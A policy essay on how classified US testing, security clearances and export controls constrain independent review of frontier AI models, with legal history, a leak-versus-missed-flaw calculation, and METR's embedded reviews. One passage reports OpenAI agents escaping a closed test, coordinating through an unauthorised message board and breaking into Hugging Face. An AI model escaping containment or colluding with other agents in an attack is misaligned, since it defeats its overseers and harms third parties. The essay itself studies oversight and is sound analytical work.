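The order was an export control, which requires a company to get a licence before giving certain technology to foreigners. It applied whether or not a person was trustworthy. Anthropic says Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for AISI's British staff. A similar order could remove foreign members from any review team halfway through its work, without warning.

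In a second dispute, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report of 24 September summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies", and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

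Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had no access either.

The administration then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They stress that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill, and a developer may not want to defy Washington for AISI's sake.

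Excluding AISI would remove one of the strongest testing teams in the world. When Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same article reports that AISI has £360 million in government money, while CAISI, its American counterpart, has about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but AISI is still larger and better funded.

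The American position has some logic. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American power grids or banks, each additional tester is another possible leak, and a government may reasonably want a few weeks to repair its own systems. A short head start would allow that and still let AISI test the model before release. But the September request set no public deadline, and if US agencies had been slow, AISI might have received a model only after millions of people were using it.

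### Clearances as leverage

A reviewer who obtains a clearance can still lose it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the denial. It reasoned that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that outsiders cannot sensibly second-guess a prediction about whether someone will betray secrets.

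Later courts have distinguished between a clearance decision and the way officials reach it. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that courts cannot weigh whether someone deserves a clearance, but can ask whether officials used unconstitutional methods. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke his clearance and those of 14 other people. The agencies did so without assessing Zaid individually, and the judge found that they had skipped the usual process because of the clients he had represented.

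The ruling came on 23 December, nine months after the order. The government agreed to restore Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but left open the possibility that the agencies would try to revoke it again, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al.* Four other judges in the same court had ruled against similar orders targeting law firms.

Arguing its appeals on 14 May 2026, the government told the judges that courts cannot review the president's reasons for revoking a clearance, even if the reason is race, religion or the holder's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* described two of the three judges as Obama appointees and expected a ruling within weeks, but none appears to have followed by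 early December. In September, a divided panel of the same appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That decision is another sign that judges hesitate to question such reasons, though the case did not concern clearances.

Even if Zaid wins, reviewers would gain only limited protection. An agency that disliked a reviewer's findings could open an individual assessment, follow every step and decide that the reviewer was no longer trustworthy. A court would have almost no power to question that judgement. Nine months is also longer than most AI reviews last, so a reviewer could win in court and still miss the whole review. The appeals court has suggested that judges might be able to review clearance decisions if a law limited the executive's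 discretion, so Congress could help by setting standards for removing panel members in a law that creates a review panel.

The pressure can also reach a reviewer's colleagues. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had led the US cybersecurity agency and had refused to support false claims that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, where Krebs worked, until officials had reviewed them. Krebs resigned less than a week later and called the decision "mine alone" (SecurityWeek, *Krebs Exits SentinelOne After Security Clearance Pulled*). Most of the cybersecurity industry stayed quiet (Insurance Journal, *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne*, 2025).

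SentinelOne had only a handful of clearances to lose. An AI evaluator that did only cleared reviews could lose all its income from one such order, so it would have a strong reason not to employ anyone who had offended the president. The nuclear panel of 1990 could criticise the Energy Department partly because its members had established reputations and did not depend on that work for a living.

### What a smaller panel misses

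An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between losing reviewers and risking leaks. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of catching a serious flaw in a safety case, independently of the others. The developer could use ten uncleared reviewers, but only three cleared reviewers are available. Each uncleared reviewer has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the evidence, compared with 0.1 percent for each cleared reviewer.

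All ten uncleared reviewers miss the flaw with probability 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or 2.8 percent. For three reviewers the figure is 34.3 percent. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent, for the ten, and 1 − 0.999³, or 0.3 percent, for the three. Two other panels help to separate the effect of size from the effect of vetting:

| Panel | Chance of missing a serious flaw | Chance of a leak |
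|---|---|---|
| Ten uncleared reviewers | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Three uncleared reviewers | 34.3% | 1.5% |
| Three cleared reviewers | 34.3% | 0.3% |
| Ten cleared reviewers | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Vetting all ten reviewers would cut the chance of a leak from 4.9 to 1.0 percent, a slightly larger reduction than shrinking the panel to three unvetted reviewers. Ten cleared reviewers would be no worse at catching flaws than ten uncleared ones, so the harm comes from the shortage of cleared people, not from the vetting.

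Suppose one safety case in ten has a serious flaw. In 1,000 reviews, the ten uncleared reviewers would miss about 3 of the 100 flawed cases, and the three cleared reviewers would miss about 34. The cleared panel would therefore miss 31.5 more flaws (before rounding) but prevent about 45.9 leaks. The cleared panel is better only if a leak does more than about 0.69 times as much harm as a missed flaw (31.5 ÷ 45.9).

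The result depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only one case in a hundred had a flaw, the threshold would fall to about 0.07 and the small panel would usually be the better choice. If half did, the threshold would rise to about 3.4.

Real reviewers do not judge independently. People with the same training or the same incomplete data tend to miss the same things, as the five scientists who reviewed the missile-defence software did. Suppose that in half of all reviews the whole panel thinks alike, and so has a 30 percent chance of catching the flaw regardless of its size. The ten reviewers would then miss 36 percent of flaws and the three would miss 52 percent. This halves the gap between them, and also halves the threshold, to about 0.34. If panels always thought alike, extra reviewers would increase the risk of leaks without catching more flaws.

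Shared judgement may affect a cleared panel more, however, because its members are more likely to come from the same few agencies and laboratories. If only the cleared panel's members think alike half the time, that panel misses 52 percent of flaws, while the open panel misses 2.8 percent. The threshold then rises to about 1.07, so a leak would have to be worse than a missed flaw to justify the clearance requirement. A developer that has to use a small panel should therefore choose people from different backgrounds, although the citizenship and sponsorship rules make this harder.

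The example also assumes that cleared and uncleared reviewers are equally good. If secret knowledge raised each cleared reviewer's chance of catching a flaw to 50 percent, the three together would miss 12.5 percent of flaws and the threshold would fall to about 0.21. Each cleared reviewer would need about a 70 percent chance to match the ten uncleared reviewers.

### Where the experts already have clearances

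Supporters of cleared review can reply that the nuclear field avoids much of this loss, because most people who understand weapon design already hold clearances. This is convincing for judging whether a model's nuclear answers are right, but less so for finding out what the model can do, because the people best at drawing out a model's abilities mostly work outside that field. A nuclear panel could clear two or three of these people in advance and draw its other members from the weapons laboratories.

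The reply applies only partly to cyberattacks. Agencies and defence contractors employ many cleared specialists, but much of the expertise is in other private firms and abroad. SentinelOne, for example, had few cleared employees and was founded by three Israelis.

The reply largely fails in biology, because most specialists work in open laboratories and publish their results. Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam made the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets, is Dutch. He could join a cleared American panel on such experiments only if an agency agreed to sponsor him under the narrow exception for foreigners.

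## What did the public lose when US model testing became classified in 2026?

The public can no longer find out how the US government reviews new American AI models, because officials keep both the tests and the rules secret. In October 2026 they refused to release any of the rules, though a White House official had earlier described them as unclassified. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also published no new model assessments for some weeks in the summer, then resumed in July with a report on a Chinese model. Cleared reviewers who thought the tests were wrong could do little to inform the public, because the government may check what they write about the work for the rest of their lives.

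### What the order made secret

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order uses the word "classified" only once, in Section 3, which gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

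The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

- ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help officials choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

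The order does not classify the framework, though Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out that officials don't have to publish it either. The agencies could therefore choose whether to publish the rules, a choice they did not have with the benchmarks. They may still share benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outsiders could learn results.

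The order does not define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress that the voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. An outsider would need the framework, and at least a description of the threshold, to judge whether any of this had happened.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

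CAISI was already in a weak position. The White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

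Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the national cyber director and the White House science office to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose classified benchmarks, but he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American companies about unsafe Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

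On 17 July CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the halt did not fully cover Chinese models when Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised reports of it in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China" where appropriate. NIST has since listed an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute, but no stand-alone assessment of a new American model.

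The centre, now called CAISSI, still has a public role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, including cyber, biological and chemical ones. The DualChem chemistry test came out of this work. But unclassified evaluations need not be made public, and the page does not commit CAISSI to publishing its findings.

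### What outsiders could check, and what they can check now

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the public can learn from an unclassified assessment. It rated the model's overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability on par with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It also covered attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and to hijack it while it was working as an agent.

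The accompanying summary, from NIST (2026), has a chart comparing American and Chinese models over time. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91 percent of the time, and a model 100 points ahead about 64 percent. The chart gives 95 percent confidence intervals, and the full report explains the method in its appendices. Because Z.ai had released the model's weights, researchers with enough computing power could download it and run their own tests.

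| What an outsider might ask | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report | Classified testing under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did officials test? | They named it | The order does not require an announcement |
| What did they find? | Published results on general ability, cyber ability and safeguards | Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| How did they test it? | The report describes the method | The benchmarks are secret |
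| How certain are they? | The chart shows confidence intervals | Not public |
| Can someone else check? | Yes, with the downloaded model | Only people whom the agencies let into the process |
| What happens next? | Nothing automatic; readers draw their own conclusions | A model over the secret threshold becomes eligible for early government access |

The comparison makes the earlier system look more open than it was, because CAISI published little about American models even before June. The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting. Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations never became public. In late 2024 it published joint tests of American models with its British counterpart, but its later public assessments were mostly of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. The public therefore lost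 a few reports and the chance of seeing more, since CAISI could have begun publishing short findings on each new model as it signed agreements with more developers.

The GLM-5.2 report also weakens the argument that publishing any measurement of cyber ability is too dangerous. In it, officials publicly reported that a model anyone could download was about as good at hacking as a leading American model from a few months earlier. They may still have reason to withhold results for a new, unreleased model that is much stronger, or for tests built from NSA secrets. In either case, they could still name the models they tested and give the broad outcome.

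Outsiders have other sources, including developers' system cards and testers such as METR and the British institute, though the White House interrupted the institute's access to American models in September. The public cannot learn from any of these sources whether an American agency thought a model was dangerous or what the agency did about it.

### Who has read the rules

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the records, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but would not describe the contents. The official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

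The next day the administration went through the framework with companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present, and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Some people in the industry felt afterward that they had received little guidance. Officials said that models whose weights anyone can download were exempt for now, but that this might change.

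That possibility matters to developers who were not invited. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules and most open-source developers had not. A small developer that planned to publish a model with strong cyber abilities could not tell whether it should contact the government first. Some smaller firms did take part, which weakens the criticism, but it still applies because the government chose whom to invite.

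Foreign governments are in a similar position. Axios could not determine whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners, and the European Union declined to comment.

### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the agencies, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction to speed up the release. It argued that developers release models every few weeks, so officials would have already applied the rules to several models by the time an answer came on the ordinary timetable.

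In its complaint, the group accepted that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified and sought only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the way officials decide who gets access. On 15 September it narrowed the request to four categories of record.

On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The government had to supply an index describing each record and its reason for withholding it:

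| Record | Pages | Legal exemptions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security; secrecy under another law; internal and presidential deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | National security; secrecy under another law; confidential business information |

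The index alone shows that messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing companies for early access before they had finished writing the rules. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI, at the government's request, gave a small group of partners a preview of its GPT-5.6 model.

The claim that the framework is a national-security secret is hard to reconcile with what officials did in August. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. If officials had classified the framework on 31 July, the company staff at the briefing four days later should have had clearances and a need to know. If they classified it after the request arrived, Executive Order 13526 required a senior official to direct the decision for that particular document. The White House official may also have been speaking imprecisely, or only some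 passages may be classified, perhaps because they mention the threshold. In that case, the law requires agencies to release the rest if they can reasonably separate it, which the cyber director's office says they cannot do.

The Exemption 3 argument relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The government would have to explain why a document it wrote itself qualifies. Exemption 5 protects frank advice inside government, but courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The government can reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so is not such a rule.

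Exemption 4 gives the government its best argument for withholding information, but the argument applies only to the list of trusted partners, not to the criteria for choosing them. Officials say they drew the list from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence, and businesses ordinarily keep such lists private.

The refusal came 84 days after the request, nearly three times as long as the government's window for examining a model. A judge can read the disputed pages in private, but courts usually give agencies a lot of latitude on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November, and there appears to have been no ruling or release by early December.

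### The argument over secret rules

The administration has said little in public to defend its decision. Mitchell heard two defences, national security and the changing nature of the document. There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of it private. A developer could game a published threshold, much as it could game published benchmarks. Naming the trusted partners would reveal to a foreign intelligence service which banks and power companies had early access to a model skilled at hacking, and it might be easier to steal the model from them than from its developer.

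Neither argument covers the ordinary procedure: how a developer asks for a decision, how long the decision takes, what qualifies a company as a trusted partner and whether anyone can appeal. The point about a changing document is weak, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them. CAISSI itself is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, a subject at least as sensitive as the steps of a voluntary review.

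Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made the same distinction. He told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a separate request for the framework and argued that the agencies holding it could not claim executive privilege over a final decision. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

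Democrats and left-leaning groups worry more about favouritism. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that companies cannot treat the framework as voluntary after the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after the administration reportedly agreed. Conner describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without the public knowing.

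There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Conner also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. He would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. His example shows why disclosure of the criteria matters, because without it honest officials would have no good way to prove that they had chosen fairly.

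On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*) asked Trump to publish the framework. Gold reported that the groups came from both the left and the right (2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) posted, they praised the administration's efforts to develop AI safely but insisted that the framework "must be public".

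Protect Democracy also points to a case in which companies and outside evaluators published quickly. In July OpenAI models escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, released their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. They reconstructed how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack.

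The parallel is imperfect because OpenAI invited the evaluators and could describe an attack that had already happened, while a classified test measures what an unreleased model could do. The episode is still directly relevant to the framework, because outside researchers now cannot tell whether the government's review would look for the same behaviour in the next model.

### What a cleared reviewer may publish

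A reviewer who has worked on the classified benchmarks cannot freely publish an article about the benchmarks' faults. The standard US nondisclosure agreement normally bars people for life from revealing classified information and requires them to ask an official when they are unsure. People with access to sensitive intelligence sign another agreement, which requires them to submit any writing related to that intelligence for prepublication review before showing it to anyone not authorised to see it. Agencies also have their own review rules, some of them broader.

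The intelligence agreement provides for an answer within 30 working days, or about six weeks. A reviewer who submitted an article on the first day of a 30-day model review might still be waiting when the model reached its trusted partners, and long manuscripts often take much longer to review.

The Supreme Court upheld the duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the agency's conduct in the last days of the Vietnam War without submitting it for review, although he had agreed to submit it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled against him, six to three and without oral argument, because he had skipped the review, and it allowed the government to take his profits from the book.

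Under lower court rulings, officials can remove properly classified information from a manuscript, but they have no general right to remove criticism or facts that the author took from public sources. An author can sue over a deletion, and the judge will ask the agency to justify it, while giving weight to the agency's view of the danger.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials and military personnel challenged the system as a whole. They argued that its rules were so vague and its reviews so slow that people censored themselves. One of them, the former military investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than six months for clearance to publish a book about the torture of detainees. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland held that the rules were a reasonable way to protect secrets and were clear enough to follow. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case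 in 2022.

Politics can also interfere with a review. In 2020, after months of work, a career official concluded that a memoir by John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then began a second review, and the government sued when Bolton went ahead with publication. A judge refused to block the book because copies were already in shops around the country, but warned that Bolton might have to give up the proceeds. The Justice Department dropped the case in 2021, after the administration changed.

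The limits on what an AI reviewer can publish depend on the kind of criticism. A member of a cleared team who believes that the benchmarks leave out an important method of attack could probably publish a general essay on what cyber tests should include, if it drew on public research and passed review. They could not name the missing method if doing so revealed the contents of the benchmarks, and they might not be free to confirm that officials had tested a particular model. A reviewer who wanted to report that officials had ignored their own procedure would face a further problem, because readers do not know the procedure and the government now treats the document describing it as secret.

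For a developer's own unclassified evidence, the main limit is still the reviewer's contract with the company.

### Going to Congress or an inspector general

Leaking classified test results to a journalist would be a crime even if the reviewer was right about the danger. The main whistleblower law for federal employees protects people who publicly expose wrongdoing or a serious threat to safety, but not if the information is classified. Reviewers can share it only with people legally authorized to receive it.

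They can start by objecting inside the agency, or take a complaint to its inspector general, an official who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking. The NSA has its own. For staff and contractors of intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also sets out a route to Congress:

1. The person sends the inspector general a complaint about an "urgent concern", which can include a serious problem in running a classified intelligence activity.
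2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the person may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on how to protect the secrets.

This is supposed to take three weeks, quick enough to matter before a 30-day review ends, but an agency can delay it by disputing whether a complaint qualifies. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence held it back. The committees received it about six weeks after the officer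 filed it, following public pressure.

A dispute over AI benchmarks could face the same objection, because testing a commercial model is not obviously an intelligence activity, even when the NSA sets the standard. The law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A reviewer who could show that officials had falsified a score would have a strong complaint, but a complaint that the threshold was too high might count as a policy disagreement. Mingyan Liu wants government-sponsored research centres to do the testing, and their staff would have to work out which whistleblower law covered their contract.

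Members of Congress do not need clearances, but the reviewer cannot assume that every member or aide is allowed to hear the details. The reviewer could still tell any congressional office, in unclassified terms, that a problem existed and which committee should ask about it. Congress could then demand a classified briefing. This is most likely to work if a committee chair is interested, and the public learns nothing unless the committee publishes a finding.

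Federal law forbids agencies from revoking someone's clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint. But inspectors general and other executive branch officials handle most enforcement, and courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not order the government to reinstate the inspectors general.

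## How can a review use dangerous evidence with few cleared reviewers?

A review needs cleared people only for the classified part of a safety case. That part is usually small, because officials cannot classify most of what a developer produces for itself. The rest still needs protection, and lighter background checks, supervised reading rooms and contracts that bring reviewers into the developer's offices can provide it. Courts and regulators have also developed ways for a cleared person to argue on behalf of people who may not see the secrets. These methods have a mixed record. Developers could also publish more, which would leave less to protect.

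### Background checks short of a clearance

The United States has a lighter check than a security clearance for scientists who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents. Since 2003 nobody may handle them without passing an FBI security risk assessment. The applicant sends fingerprints and a short form, and the FBI searches its databases for disqualifying facts that Congress listed. These include a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use, past commitment to a mental institution, and, for anyone who is not a permanent US resident, citizenship of a country that the government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. An approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous of these agents, such as anthrax, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is reliable and keep that judgement up to date.

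This FBI check suits biological evidence better than a clearance does. It does not cover debts, relatives or foreign friends, and most foreigners can pass. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, could join a classified American panel only under a narrow exception, but he could in principle pass this check. The grounds for refusal are a fixed list, so officials have little room to turn away a critic, and applicants can appeal.

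But the FBI can find only what is on record. Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, was still working with anthrax several years after the checks began. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him over the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that he had sent them, although a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from.

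The rules also apply only to organisms and toxins, not documents about them, so a developer cannot ask the FBI to check someone who will only read transcripts. Congress would have to extend the law to allow such checks. Until then, a company can hire a commercial screening firm, but these firms cannot search the government's terrorism databases.

### Supervised reading rooms

The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how far a toxic cloud could spread in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. The agency planned to post these scenarios online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target, and in August 1999 Congress passed a law to block the posting.

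Under the rules that followed in 2000, anyone can read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms around the country. Visitors show identification and sign in, and they may take notes but not make copies. Each month they may see the scenarios for any ten plants, plus those for plants in the emergency-planning district where they live or work. Plant owners may still publish their own scenarios.

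The rooms protect the information mainly by making it tedious to collect. The quota lets people who live beside a plant find out how much danger they are in, but it slows anyone who wants to rank every plant in the country. The programme covers roughly 12,000 plants, so one reader taking ten a month would need a century. A hundred cooperating readers would need only a year, and the rules do not require any of them to be vetted.

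A developer could combine the room with a background check and keep the dangerous transcripts on its own screens. The main drawback would be reading time. At five minutes each, the 6,829 conversations in the Amazon study would take one person about 14 working weeks to read. Reviewers could instead read a random sample. A sample of 300 would take about 25 hours, and if the graders had badly misjudged one conversation in a hundred, it would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those errors.

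A few cleared reviewers can work from a sample of the evidence only if they choose the sample themselves. They also need software in the review room to search the files and recalculate scores, or they will only be checking the developer's arithmetic. Someone other than the developer should inspect their notes when they leave, because the developer could remove embarrassing observations along with dangerous ones.

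### Cleared opponents in closed hearings

Subpart I of Part 2 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations covers licence hearings that involve classified evidence. People who oppose a licence can see classified evidence used in the hearing if they, or their lawyers and experts, have the required clearance. Anyone who wants to introduce such evidence must give every party an unclassified statement of what it contains, as accurate and complete as possible. The presiding officer then decides whether the statement can replace the classified document without harming a party or the public interest. If the document is admitted and a party has had no chance to see it, the commission must consider that when deciding how much weight to give the document.

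These rules help only opponents whose issue the commission agrees to hear. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, opposed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and asked for a closed hearing on sensitive documents about a possible terrorist attack. The commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

Britain has gone further by supplying a cleared opponent. Since 1997, the Attorney General has been able to appoint a special advocate in immigration cases that involve national security. The advocate is a vetted barrister who sees the secret evidence and argues against the government on behalf of the person concerned. Parliament later extended the system to other kinds of case. The advocate can speak freely to the person and their lawyers before reading the secret material, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss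 the case with them. The government learns of any such request and can object.

The advocate may therefore read an allegation that the person could easily disprove and be unable to ask them about it. Control orders restricted suspects' movements. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that suspects under these orders had to be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions, even if the rest stayed secret.

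The Home Office gave contradictory accounts of one false passport in two separate appeals, which came to light in 2006 because the same special advocate happened to be acting in both. Need-to-know rules that gave every case a different advocate would have hidden the contradiction. A reviewer who worked on several developers' models could notice similar contradictions, but would also be more likely to carry one company's secrets to another.

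An AI review panel could borrow this arrangement, with its uncleared members in the position of the client. They would write down their questions before the cleared members opened the classified file, since a conversation afterwards might reveal classified information. For example, a specialist in testing models could ask whether the testers let the model try each test question several times, and a cleared physicist could bring back the answer without describing any of the test questions.

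### Reviewers inside the company

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has tried the contractual route more thoroughly than anyone else. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key staff (METR, 2025). When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and published a judgement of the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound (METR, 2026).

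Full access also let METR challenge the argument itself. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

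Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their work or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its check. Readers still cannot know whether the possibility of a veto made them write more cautiously from the start.

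On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require some redactions. It gave its other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, less access and narrower rights to publish. The specialists most likely to need hazardous biological evidence may therefore have the weaker terms.

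Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, without payment. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

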